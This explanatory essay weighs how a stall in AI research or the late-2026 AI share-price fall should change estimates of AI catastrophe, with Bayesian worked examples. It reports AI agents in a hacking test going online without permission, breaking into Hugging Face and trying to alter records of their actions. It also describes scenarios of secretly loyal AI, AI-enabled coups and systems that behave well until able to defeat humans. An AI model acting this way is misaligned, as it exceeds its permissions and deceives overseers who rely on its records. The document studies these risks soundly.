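### AI-enabled coups

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials who will cooperate. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need, and describes three ways it could help a small group take power:

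- Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them.
- An AI company's chief executive could build systems that are secretly loyal to that executive, then sell them to the government or the army.
- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

Acceleration adds most to the likelihood of the last of these, because the best AI gives its owners a greater advantage when everyone else's is years behind. In an example from Forethought, a company's AI invents years' worth of new technology in months. The company builds up an industry of factories and robots, and when the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of small drones. Building an army in secret would be far harder at the ordinary pace of progress, since it would take years and many people would notice.

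A coup using AI soldiers and officials loyal to one leader doesn't require AI progress to accelerate. An army could introduce robots over twenty years, and their design could still give too much weight to the president's orders. The robots wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

The risk of secret loyalties depends more on automation than on the speed of AI progress. Planting them in a leading AI system today would take a lot of technical work, and other employees would probably notice. But even during a stall, a chief executive whose researchers were all AI systems could tell them to do the work, and then have each generation pass the loyalty on to the next.

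All of these scenarios need AI well beyond the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published the report, and most also need governments or armies to rely on it heavily, which is a good reason to keep near-term estimates low. Slower progress would also give legislatures time to require armies to buy from several suppliers and split control of their robots among several officers, as Forethought recommends. But leaders who want obedient AI would have more time too. The risk of a coup by 2035 should therefore fall, but the eventual risk should fall only slightly. Someone who doesn't count a human dictatorship as an AI catastrophe can leave this route out.

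### Loss of control after gradual progress

Paul Christiano's warning about building superintelligence without better alignment, described earlier, applies however slowly superintelligence arrives. Chan and colleagues describe how systems more capable than today's might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that people would struggle to shut down.

Acceleration mainly affects when this route becomes dangerous. Someone who expected AI to reach the dangerous level in 2032, partly because of automated research, might now expect it in 2040. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2035 through this route should fall sharply, but the danger will still be there in 2040 unless people use the extra years to reduce it.

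Optimists reply that people would use the extra years to reduce the risk, which is why the last section lowered the conditional risk for gradual progress. But extra years help less against an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to defeat humans, because such a system might pass every earlier test.

A stall also shifts some of a forecaster's probability from an explosion to gradual progress, and people could still lose control if advanced AI arrives slowly. This roughly cancels the benefit of the extra time, so the eventual risk from gradual loss of control may change little, or rise for someone who had been fairly sure of an explosion.

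### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control permanently without any jump in AI's abilities and without AI systems working together to seize power. They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, so even dictators have a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

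If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would lose much of their reason to look after people. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies could ignore strikes. Voters might try to protect their position by law, but AI companies could spend their growing wealth on changing the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think most people might at first grow richer while their share of economic power shrank, but that in the worst case they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

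This argument doesn't require AI progress to accelerate, but it does require AI to become better than people at almost every job, which today's models are not. If automated AI research stalled but ordinary progress continued, this outcome would come later. A permanent plateau at the 2026 level would probably prevent it, because people would still do a large share of the work.

Wages would be a poor guide to the danger. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If AI stalled halfway through this process, wages could stay good for years, and people might take that as proof that the worry was mistaken.

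Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios in which a society slides towards catastrophe include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the slide. People notice when they are losing out, and they form parties, strike and vote. Jedlička thinks a slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition would be unlike most of history.

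This is a serious objection, and local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But these successes don't show that people could still resist successfully after losing their jobs and most of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues also expect countries and companies that hold back to lose out to competitors, so opponents would have to win in many places at once.

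A stall could help or hurt this resistance. It would give people more time to organise and pass laws before their labour lost its value. But Jedlička thinks the biggest upheavals might come from people expecting powerful AI. If a stall makes them stop expecting it, they may also stop organising against it, while companies quietly hand over more work to AI. Nobody has measured either effect, so estimates of the eventual risk from this route should stay about the same. Most people's estimates of the risk by 2035 were already low, because the process would probably take decades.

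Jedlička also describes a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption add up until society collapses. Its early stages could happen with less capable AI than Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires, so a stall would do less to prevent them. But countries have recovered from severe crises before, so the scenario needs an explanation of why they wouldn't recover from this one.

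### Cyberattacks with existing models

Criminals and spies are already using AI to attack computer systems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The attackers run AI agents using software that security specialists designed to test their clients' defences. They combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

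The NCSC had forecast in 2025 that most attackers would adapt commercial and open models in this way. In January 2024, it had also forecast how AI would help attackers over the following two years, assuming no major breakthrough in transformative AI. The agency could therefore foresee much of this danger without expecting an intelligence explosion.

A stall in 2027 wouldn't remove the AI attack tools already in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such software. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If the best models stopped improving altogether, open ones could catch up, which would give more attackers access to the most dangerous abilities that then existed.

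Even so, this is evidence of harm, not of catastrophe. The NCSC told Martin's readers that the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, are easy to detect and would nearly all have been stopped by ordinary precautions. In the year to August 2026, which ended just before the rise the NCSC reported, the agency dealt with 80 nationally significant cyber incidents of all kinds, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A cyberattack in 2025 cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million. In December of that year, attackers whom Britain and EU states linked to Russian intelligence targeted Poland's energy grid and could have cut off power to 500,000 people in winter. Both figures come from Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Attacks on that scale can kill people, but they are very far from causing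 extinction.

To cause a catastrophe as defined here, a cyberattack would probably have to set off something worse, such as a nuclear war or the capture of an automated army. Someone who counts only extinction or permanent loss of control as a catastrophe should give this route very little probability, with or without a stall, but someone who also counts $100 billion of losses, as one of the surveys described earlier did, could reasonably give it a substantial probability.

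AI progress still makes the threat from hacking worse, and a stall would delay further jumps in capability. In *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, KBY Technologies reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC responded on 1 December by warning that progress in leading models had changed the risk for every organisation.

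A pause in AI progress would also give defenders time. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC expects AI to become the best defence against these attacks once the technology matures. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, thinks attackers will benefit more until then. If he is right, a pause could leave organisations exposed for the first few years and better protected afterwards. The risk by 2035 should stay about the same, and the risk after that could fall slightly.

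### Biological weapons

The answers to the same two questions are less certain for biology. Misuse can happen without faster AI progress, but a person with a helpful model still has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and avoid being caught. It is harder to judge whether existing models help enough with those steps to make a pandemic much more likely than to judge whether they can break into computers, because the NCSC can count cyberattacks, while nobody has a comparable record of attempted AI-assisted pandemics.

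Slower progress helps defenders more against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. Companies can send out a software update within hours, but governments need years to build vaccine factories, stockpile masks and install better ventilation. Slower progress would give governments a chance to do this before AI made the most dangerous designs available, although they might not take it.

On the other hand, people would spend more years with AI that can help make a pathogen but can't yet protect them from one. Forethought suggests that early AI might raise the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic until superintelligence arrives and ends that risk, in which case delay would add to the danger. Chan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, have the opposite concern, that an intelligence explosion would leave too little time to prepare.

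The right view depends mostly on whether advanced AI would end the threat or increase it. If it would end the threat, a ten-year delay adds ten years of exposure. That raises the risk by 0.2 percentage points at the rate of 0.02% a year used earlier, or by 0.1 if better defences halve the rate. If advanced AI would put far deadlier weapons within reach, the delay postpones the worst period and gives governments time to prepare for it. Forethought weakly expects that wider use of AI with about early-2026 capabilities would do more good than harm overall, which is a reason not to raise this estimate much.

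### Failures of agents already in use

Before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI had told roughly 1,200 agents to complete hacking tests separately from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents, running on mid-2026 models, set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

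Later that month, an agent that the AI Security Institute was testing proposed a malicious change to the code of a real, public software project. The institute's security monitoring raised an alert, and staff shut down every test within an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had switched off some of the safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The institute says the public doesn't get access to models under those conditions.

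These incidents show that AI agents can cause harm that nobody asked for, even without further progress in AI. In each case, though, people found out what had happened and regained control. To cause a catastrophe, the agents would have had to survive a determined effort to shut them down and then gain control of something that billions of people depend on, which no existing system has shown it can do.

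The risk of catastrophe from accidents involving AI agents is very small and should stay roughly the same during a stall. Companies would keep deploying agents, perhaps in power stations and banks that had been waiting for the technology to settle down, and this would create more opportunities for accidents. But engineers would also have time to learn how a particular generation of agents fails, as they do with aircraft that stay in service for decades. If the agents become much more capable, the risk falls under loss of control after gradual progress.

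### Which estimates could rise

A route to catastrophe can become more likely even as the total probability of catastrophe falls. This happens mainly because a stall in automated AI research makes an intelligence explosion less likely and gradual progress more likely, which also makes the dangers of gradual progress more likely.

For example, someone might start with a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives through an explosion, a 40% chance that it arrives gradually and a 10% chance that it never arrives. After a stall, they might change these to 10%, 75% and 15%. The table shows how their estimate of eventual risk changes if they still consider each kind of arrival as dangerous as before. The misuse row assumes that a ten-year delay adds 0.2 percentage points of risk.

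| Route | Risk if an explosion happens | Risk if progress is gradual | Eventual risk before the stall | Eventual risk after the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control | 8% | 0% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Seizure of power by a few people | 3% | 2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Loss of control after gradual progress | 0% | 4% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 1% | 2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Misuse before advanced AI arrives | – | – | 0.3% | 0.5% |
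| Total | 12% | 8% | 9.5% | 7.7% |

Three of the five routes become more likely and together add 1.9 points, while the other two lose 3.7. The total therefore falls by 1.8 points, even though the risk of gradual loss of control nearly doubles.

The total would rise if this person thought advanced AI was only a twentieth as dangerous. The first four routes would then add up to 0.46% before the stall and 0.36% after it, but including misuse would bring the totals to 0.76% and 0.86%. The rise would be smaller for someone who counts only extinction, since most of the disasters behind the 0.02% figure would leave survivors.

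It is harder to say whether war becomes more or less likely. Forethought thinks great-power conflict may be especially likely in the years before superintelligence, as countries fear falling behind, so a longer wait could mean more years of danger. But if it becomes obvious that no country is about to gain a decisive lead, governments have less reason to attack. The danger might ease during a stall and return when progress picks up. Surplus hardware and cuts to safety funding, discussed in the last section, could also make several routes to catastrophe more likely.

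### Direction of change for each route

The table below assumes a lasting stall in automated AI research, with AI still improving at its ordinary pace. If an investment bust only delays progress for a few years, eventual risk should change much less.

| Route | Risk by 2035 | Eventual risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control during an explosion | Large fall | Large fall | Needs acceleration, though automated research weakens oversight at any speed |
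| Decisive lead for one state or company | Large fall | Fall | Rivals can catch up unless a government or monopoly stops them |
| AI-enabled coup | Fall | Slight fall | Secret weapons programmes need speed, but obedient AI in the army or government doesn't |
| Loss of control after gradual progress | Fall | Little change, or a rise for people who expected an explosion | The dangerous systems come later, and more of the probability is now on gradual progress |
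| Gradual loss of human influence | Little change from a low level | Little change, or a rise for people who expected an explosion | Needs AI that outcompetes people at most work, but no acceleration |
| Cyber misuse | Little change | Little change or a slight fall | Attackers already have the tools, and defenders get more time |
| Biological misuse | Little change | Uncertain, perhaps a slight rise | More years of exposure, but more time to build physical defences |
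| Failures of agents already in use | Little change from a very low level | Little change | Existing agents cause harm, but people have been able to stop them |
| War over AI | Uncertain | Uncertain | Less fear of a sudden lead, but possibly more years of rivalry |

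## Worked example: the fall in AI share prices in late 2026

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,599.79 on 6 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, it dropped 5%, its biggest fall in 19 months. In the week ending 20 November it lost 10%, its worst week since March 2020, as KIOS's *The AI boom had a really bad week* reports.

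Some investors had hoped that Anthropic's initial public offering that week would revive the market. The offering, the largest ever, priced the shares at $83. They rose 17% on their first day and fell more than 8% on the next. On 25 November they traded as low as $73.85, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*. That morning the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest companies, was briefly 20% below its October record. Chip shares had fallen more than 43% since June.

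The companies in the worst trouble were the "neoclouds", which borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. The largest, CoreWeave, had bonds yielding almost 18%, a return investors demand only when they see a serious chance of not being repaid. The cost of insuring against a default reached a record for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Prices then partly recovered. By 1 December Anthropic's shares had risen to $110.76, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,186.78, 12.4% below its record. The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) links the fall to reports that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late and that OpenAI was behind its fourth-quarter revenue targets. Chip shares were still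 up 32% for the year.

### Share prices fell, but spending had not

A fall in share prices is only part of an investment bust. By early December lending had become very expensive for the weakest borrowers, but the big companies were still building. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) reports that Alphabet was planning a $17 billion data centre campus in Georgia, and its shares fell 2.8% because investors disliked the cost. Amazon was raising $13 billion. An AI developer had just signed a $7.2 billion lease with Hut 8, a data centre company.

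Companies plan such projects long in advance, so these announcements can't show what the companies will spend in 2028. The recovery in share prices isn't conclusive either. The economist Paul Krugman points out in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* that the dot-com bust began with a fall about as large as this one, followed by calm and then a bigger plunge. A forecaster in December 2026 therefore has to allow for a bust, whether or not it spreads to spending.

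### Interest rates and debt

In September the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years, and investors expected another rise in December. By 4 December the US government was paying 5.01% to borrow for ten years, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Inflation was 3.8%, according to Mint's *Nasdaq 100 plunges nearly 5%, briefly enters bear-market zone*, and the war with Iran had pushed up the price of oil. These reasons for higher rates had little to do with what AI can do.

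Higher interest rates hurt AI companies more than they would have a few years ago because the companies now borrow so much. Many also depend on one another for money. Katie Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* cites a Bank for International Settlements finding that more than half of the investment AI firms receive comes from other AI firms. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in Anthropic and CoreWeave, which buy its chips. If one company runs out of money, a supplier that has invested in it can lose both a customer and its investment.

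This explains why a modest rise in rates could cause a large fall in prices. Such a fall makes a cut in spending more likely, but it is not evidence about whether advanced AI is close.

### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI and slower construction of data centres. Several states also held votes on whether to delay or restrict data centres, and Martin reports that voters sided against the technology companies almost every time. Share prices rose on the first day after the elections, then fell sharply as investors took in what the results meant for AI.

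Frank Flight, a strategist at Citadel Securities, expects at least some of the projects to move to friendlier states. Finding new sites, power and permits takes time, so he expects delays and higher costs, but a smaller effect on total investment. The elections are a reason for forecasters to move arrival dates slightly later, but they aren't evidence about whether the research will succeed.

### Nvidia's leadership crisis

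Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November. Investors worried about who would manage Nvidia's many investments and loan guarantees, and its shares fell 23% in the week of Anthropic's flotation. The board reinstated him on 23 November and the shares rose 31% that day, but soon began falling again.

Nvidia alone accounted for about 23% of the Nasdaq-100's fall by 25 November, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100较纪录高点跌20%逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元市值蒸发，芯片股领跌* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. Higher interest rates and the elections also hurt Nvidia, so they caused some of that 23%. The scandal may have damaged other companies' shares too, but it can't explain why CoreWeave's had already lost 70% of their value by 5 November.

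### Cheap rival models

In Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, the economist Dean Baker argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't earn enough because AI is too cheap. Their best models cost up to $40 per million tokens of output, which is about 750,000 words. A Chinese model that anyone can download would write 75 twenty-page papers, roughly the same amount of text, for 47 cents. Baker thinks cheap models are good enough for the vast majority of uses.

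If Baker is right, competition is destroying the profits, and as explained earlier, that is slightly more likely if advanced AI is close. But he also says that almost nobody has any use for the most advanced models, and weak demand for them would leave companies with less money to develop better ones.

### Valuations that profits could not justify

Krugman, like Baker, doubts whether the leading companies can keep competitors out. He calls AI a remarkable technology but notes that US productivity is growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average. He argues that even if AI makes the economy grow much faster, today's leading companies may not be the ones that profit.

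In a conversation with Krugman (2026) in *bubbel trubbel*, Jared Bernstein, another economist, puts the industry's current revenue at a little under $300 billion and estimates that it needs $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its planned spending. That spending is planned up to 2030, so the companies have a few years to close the gap, but their revenue would have to grow extremely fast.

Zitron (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*. He adds up more than $4 trillion of future payments that AI and cloud companies have promised or guaranteed, and argues that much of the system depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay their bills. His total may count some computing twice, since Anthropic can owe Google for a data centre that Google itself leases. But the dependence is real, as about $24 billion of Microsoft's $34 billion in AI revenue last financial year came from OpenAI.

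These arguments are mostly about who will make money. Only the low revenue and productivity figures are evidence about capability, because AI that was about to do most professional work should already be very useful to employers. That evidence is weak, since companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

Jason Furman, the third economist in the conversation, says a small chance of "taking over everything in the world" could justify Anthropic's share price. Suppose a company would be worth $400 billion as an ordinary business and $15 trillion if it came to dominate the world economy. With a 4% chance of dominance it is worth $984 billion, and with a 2% chance $692 billion. That fall of two percentage points cuts the share price by 30%, so valuations could have been sensible and still fallen. Investors could have lowered the chance they assign to dominance because they expect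 less of AI, or only because they expect more competition.

### What AI did in the same weeks

On 20 November, the last day of the Nasdaq's worst week since 2020, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Alpöge chose a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof on 21 November, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

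Zvi reports that Anthropic also resolved an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem by proving that VP is not equal to VNP. OpenAI and Google had released strong new models. Earlier in the month, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

None of this fits the idea that share prices fell because AI had stopped improving. As with Patel's forecast, though, progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about fields where results are harder to check.

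Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, according to Croucher. This shows that customers were still buying chips in large numbers before the worst of the fall in share prices. It is weaker evidence that they can keep buying them, because Nvidia helps to finance some of those customers.

### A starting estimate

Suppose that on 6 October a forecaster gave advanced AI a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, a 35% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. They thought its arrival would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, whatever the date, and that any catastrophe would follow quickly. They therefore estimated the risk of catastrophe at 55% × 10%, or 5.5%, by the end of 2035, and at 90% × 10%, or 9%, eventually. All the inputs are illustrative, including the weights and likelihood ratios below.

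The forecaster first considers what the fall in prices implies about AI. They give each explanation for the fall a weight (the probability that it was the main cause) and a likelihood ratio for the claim that advanced AI would arrive by 2035 if funding continued.

| Main cause of the fall | Weight | Likelihood ratio | Chance of arrival by 2035 if this was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates and debt | 35% | 1 | 55% |
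| Midterm elections and data centre limits | 20% | 1 | 55% |
| Nvidia's leadership crisis | 15% | 1 | 55% |
| Cheap rival models | 10% | 1.1 | 57% |
| Valuations that profits could not justify | 20% | 0.8 | 49% |
| Weighted average | | | 54.1% |

Bayes' rule gives the figures in the last column. The average falls by less than one percentage point because the forecaster thinks most of the likely causes were unrelated to AI's abilities. The remaining 45.9% is split between "later" and "never" in the same proportions as before, which makes "never" 10.2%.

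### Adjusting for less money and for the danger on arrival

The forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that companies will now cut their spending enough to delay advanced AI by two years. Long contracts are one reason the estimate isn't higher. Zitron notes that Anthropic has made more than $435 billion of commitments that it can't cancel, so unless Anthropic runs out of money, much of the computing capacity will probably get built.

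A two-year delay pushes arrivals due in 2034 or 2035 past the 2035 deadline. The forecaster had given those two years 8 of the original 55 percentage points, or 7.9 points after the first step. If spending falls, the chance of arrival by 2035 therefore drops from 54.1% to about 46.3%, calculated from unrounded figures. The delay doesn't change the chance that advanced AI ever arrives.

The danger on arrival could rise or fall. A short delay gives safety researchers a little more time, and the new Congress may regulate AI more strictly, but a spending cut would probably also reduce funding for safety research. The forecaster raises this conditional risk slightly, to 10.5%, if spending falls, and otherwise leaves it at 10%. Anthropic's shares were well above their offer price in early December, so safety funders who owned them had not yet lost much compared with the shares' value at the flotation.

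| | Before the fall | After, if spending holds up (60%) | After, if spending falls (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2035 | 55% | 54.1% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| Arrival after 2035 | 35% | 35.7% | 43.6% | 38.8% |
| Never | 10% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Conditional risk | 10% | 10% | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| Risk by 2035 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Eventual risk | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.4% | 9.2% |

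Risk by 2035 falls from 5.5% to 5.2%, and eventual risk rises from 9.0% to 9.2%. The rise comes entirely from the guess about safety funding and is too small to mean much. If the forecaster had left the conditional risk at 10%, eventual risk would still round to 9.0%.

### Adding the technical news

A forecaster who updates on the bad financial news but ignores the good technical news will get a biased result. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been astonishing in 2024, but by November 2026 AI had already solved several famous problems, so the proof should have changed people's estimates less. Suppose the forecaster thinks the technical news as a whole was 1.25 times as likely in a world where advanced AI would arrive by 2035 with continued funding as in one where it would not.

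The chance of arrival by 2035, before any delay from lower spending, then rises from 54.1% to 59.6%. After the same adjustments for spending and conditional risk, risk by 2035 is 5.7% and eventual risk is 9.3%, both higher than on 6 October. Someone who had fully expected proofs like these should use a ratio of 1 and stay at 5.2% by 2035 and 9.2% eventually.

### The same events with a sceptic's inputs

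A sceptic might start with a 15% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2035, a 45% chance that it arrives later and a 40% chance that it never does, and put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if it arrives. That gives a risk of 0.30% by 2035 and an eventual risk of 1.2%.

This sceptic gives a 60% weight to the possibility that share prices fell because profits couldn't justify the valuations. They also read the weak revenue as a sign that AI isn't good enough to be worth its cost, so they give this cause a likelihood ratio of 0.4. They give the other causes the remaining 40% and a ratio of 1, which leaves the chance of arrival by 2035 at 15%. If valuations were the cause, that chance drops to 6.6%. The weighted average over all the causes is 10.0%.

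The sceptic also sees an 80% chance that spending will fall enough to delay advanced AI by four years. They had put 8 of their original 15 percentage points on the last four years before the deadline, so such a delay would lower the chance of arrival by 2035 from 10.0% to 4.6%. Including the 20% chance that spending does not fall that far, the overall chance is 5.7%. The sceptic sees no reason to change the 2%.

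| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2035, before | 5.5% | 0.30% |
| Risk by 2035, after | 5.2% | 0.11% |
| Eventual risk, before | 9.0% | 1.20% |
| Eventual risk, after | 9.2% | 1.15% |

The sceptic's risk by 2035 falls by more than three-fifths, while the worried forecaster's falls by about a twentieth. But the sceptic's eventual risk hardly changes, because most of the lost probability shifts to later decades and the sceptic still thinks advanced AI will probably arrive one day.

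### Which input matters most

To see why the two people end up so far apart, we can take the worried forecaster's calculation, without the technical news, and replace one set of inputs at a time with the sceptic's. For the spending inputs, we assume that the worried forecaster had put 16 of the 55 points on 2032 to 2035.

| Inputs taken from the sceptic | Risk by 2035 | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|
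| None | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Conditional risk of 2% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Starting arrival dates | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Causes of the fall and their likelihood ratios | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Chance of a spending cut and length of the delay | 4.3% | 9.3% |

Both results depend most on the conditional risk, and the fall in share prices provides almost no evidence about it. So two people who disagreed on 6 October about how dangerous advanced AI would be had little reason to agree more closely on 4 December.

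Of the inputs that the fall in prices affects, the explanation for the fall matters most to the risk of AI catastrophe by 2035. Finding out why AI companies earn so little would therefore improve an estimate more than following the Nasdaq would.

### Facts that would change the result

Counting cancelled data centres can overstate a fall in investment, because a company may drop a site in Texas and build the same capacity elsewhere. The big cloud companies' total spending plans for 2027 and 2028 are a better guide. If the companies clearly cut those plans, the worried forecaster can raise the chance of a spending cut from 40% to 100%. A recession would make cuts more likely by reducing the profits from their other businesses, and Krugman thinks a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession (*After the Bubble Bursts*).

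Cuts to research budgets would matter more than cuts to the computing that serves customers, because researchers need chips for experiments. The table assumes that deep cuts would delay advanced AI by four years.

Slower gains in capability would have the largest effect if AI was doing much of the research and the slowdown lasted about a year. The table uses a likelihood ratio of 0.3 for that case. Each row separately adjusts the worried forecaster's results of 5.2% and 9.2%.

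| Later discovery | Risk by 2035 | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spending holds up | 5.4% | 9.0% |
| Companies cut spending, causing a two-year delay | 4.9% | 9.4% |
| Companies cut research budgets deeply, causing a four-year delay | 4.0% | 9.4% |
| Customers give up on AI agents because they don't work well enough (likelihood ratio 0.5) | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| Capability gains slow for a year despite automated research (likelihood ratio 0.3) | 2.5% | 8.5% |

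The forecaster shouldn't multiply the last two ratios together if both things happen, since customers might leave because the models had stopped improving.

OpenAI's missed revenue targets could be an early sign of what the fourth row describes. They could also mean that customers had switched to Anthropic or to a cheap Chinese model, or that OpenAI had set its targets too high. Figures on how many customers stopped using AI altogether, and why, would help distinguish between these explanations.

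## Common mistakes, and fixing the update in advance

After AI share prices fell, the worried forecaster's estimate of eventual risk rose slightly, from 9.0% to 9.2%. A sceptic could fairly ask whether it would also have risen if prices had climbed. If so, the forecaster's reasoning is flawed, because an estimate should not go up regardless of whether prices rise or fall.

### Conservation of expected evidence

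In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, and a good life as proof too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Someone who followed a single trial would hear only one of these arguments and might find it sensible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, retells this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* to illustrate a rule of probability. (Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation.) For an event that may or may not happen:

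estimate now = (chance of the event × estimate if it happens) + (chance it doesn't × estimate if it doesn't)

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe by 2040 at 10%. They see a 30% chance of a stall in automated AI research, which would lower their estimate to 6%. The stall contributes 30% × 6%, or 1.8 percentage points, to today's 10%. The other 8.2 points have to come from the 70% chance of no stall, so without a stall their estimate must rise to 8.2/0.7, or about 11.7%. If they would instead stay at 10%, their estimate today should be 8.8%.

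The worried forecaster can pass the same test. If they thought share prices had a 40% chance of falling, they should have been ready to lower their estimate of the eventual risk to about 8.9% if prices held up.

The rule also means that anyone who would lower an estimate after a bust must raise it after a boom. Say a bust and a boom each have a 25% chance, and nothing much happens otherwise. If a bust would lower the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2035 from 5% to 4%, and an uneventful market would leave it at 5%, a boom must raise it to 6%. In early December 2026, chip shares were still up 32% for the year despite their steep fall. Someone who ignored the rise and then cut their estimate because of the fall counted only the news that favored a lower estimate.

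An unbiased estimate can still be more likely to fall than to rise. Suppose the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2035 is 5%, and there is a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives next year, which would raise the estimate to 10%. If advanced AI doesn't arrive, the estimate falls to 4.4%. The estimate therefore has a 90% chance of falling slightly, and a long run of small reductions isn't a sign of bias. This reasoning applies only to estimates with a fixed end date, because "within ten years" covers a different period every January.

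### Five ways to get the update wrong

People often treat "not yet" as "never". They cut their estimate of eventual risk by the same fraction as their estimate for the next decade, perhaps without noticing that this assumes advanced AI is now much less likely ever to arrive or much less dangerous. In the earlier example, five years without advanced AI raised the probability that it never arrives only from 10% to 16%. Writing down that probability before and after the news makes the mistake easy to catch.

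Elon Musk made the opposite mistake. Every year from about 2018 to 2025, he predicted that Teslas would drive themselves within roughly a year, and each time he postponed the date without becoming less confident. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of a method that gives an event an 80% chance of happening within a year, while a rival method gives it 5%. One year without the event should cut their confidence in the method to 65%, and a second to 29%. Forecasters can reasonably move their dates as evidence comes in, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. But a forecaster whose dates only ever move later, by about as much time as has passed, should start to doubt the method.

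Forecasters can also mistake a stall and an investment bust for independent pieces of evidence when one caused the other. Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years if funding continues. Applying likelihood ratios of 0.4 for a stall and 0.5 for a bust lowers the estimate to 12%. But if investors left only because they heard about the stall, the bust adds no evidence and the estimate should be 21%. If a loss of funding caused the stall, the stall adds almost no evidence. Before applying the second ratio, the forecaster should ask how likely the second event was under each hypothesis, given the first.

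Some people lower their estimate of every risk because one argument failed. In the earlier table of routes to catastrophe, a stall cut the risk of sudden loss of control by four-fifths, but the total fell only from 9.5% to 7.7%. Cutting every route by four-fifths would have given a total of 1.9%. If all of someone's estimates fall by the same fraction, they have probably not considered the routes separately.

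A final mistake is to judge the risk by the reputation of those who warned of it, as much of the public might after a crash. Someone who wrongly expected advanced AI by 2027 deserves less trust about dates, but their argument that advanced AI would be hard to control is weaker only if it relied on the same assumptions as the forecast.

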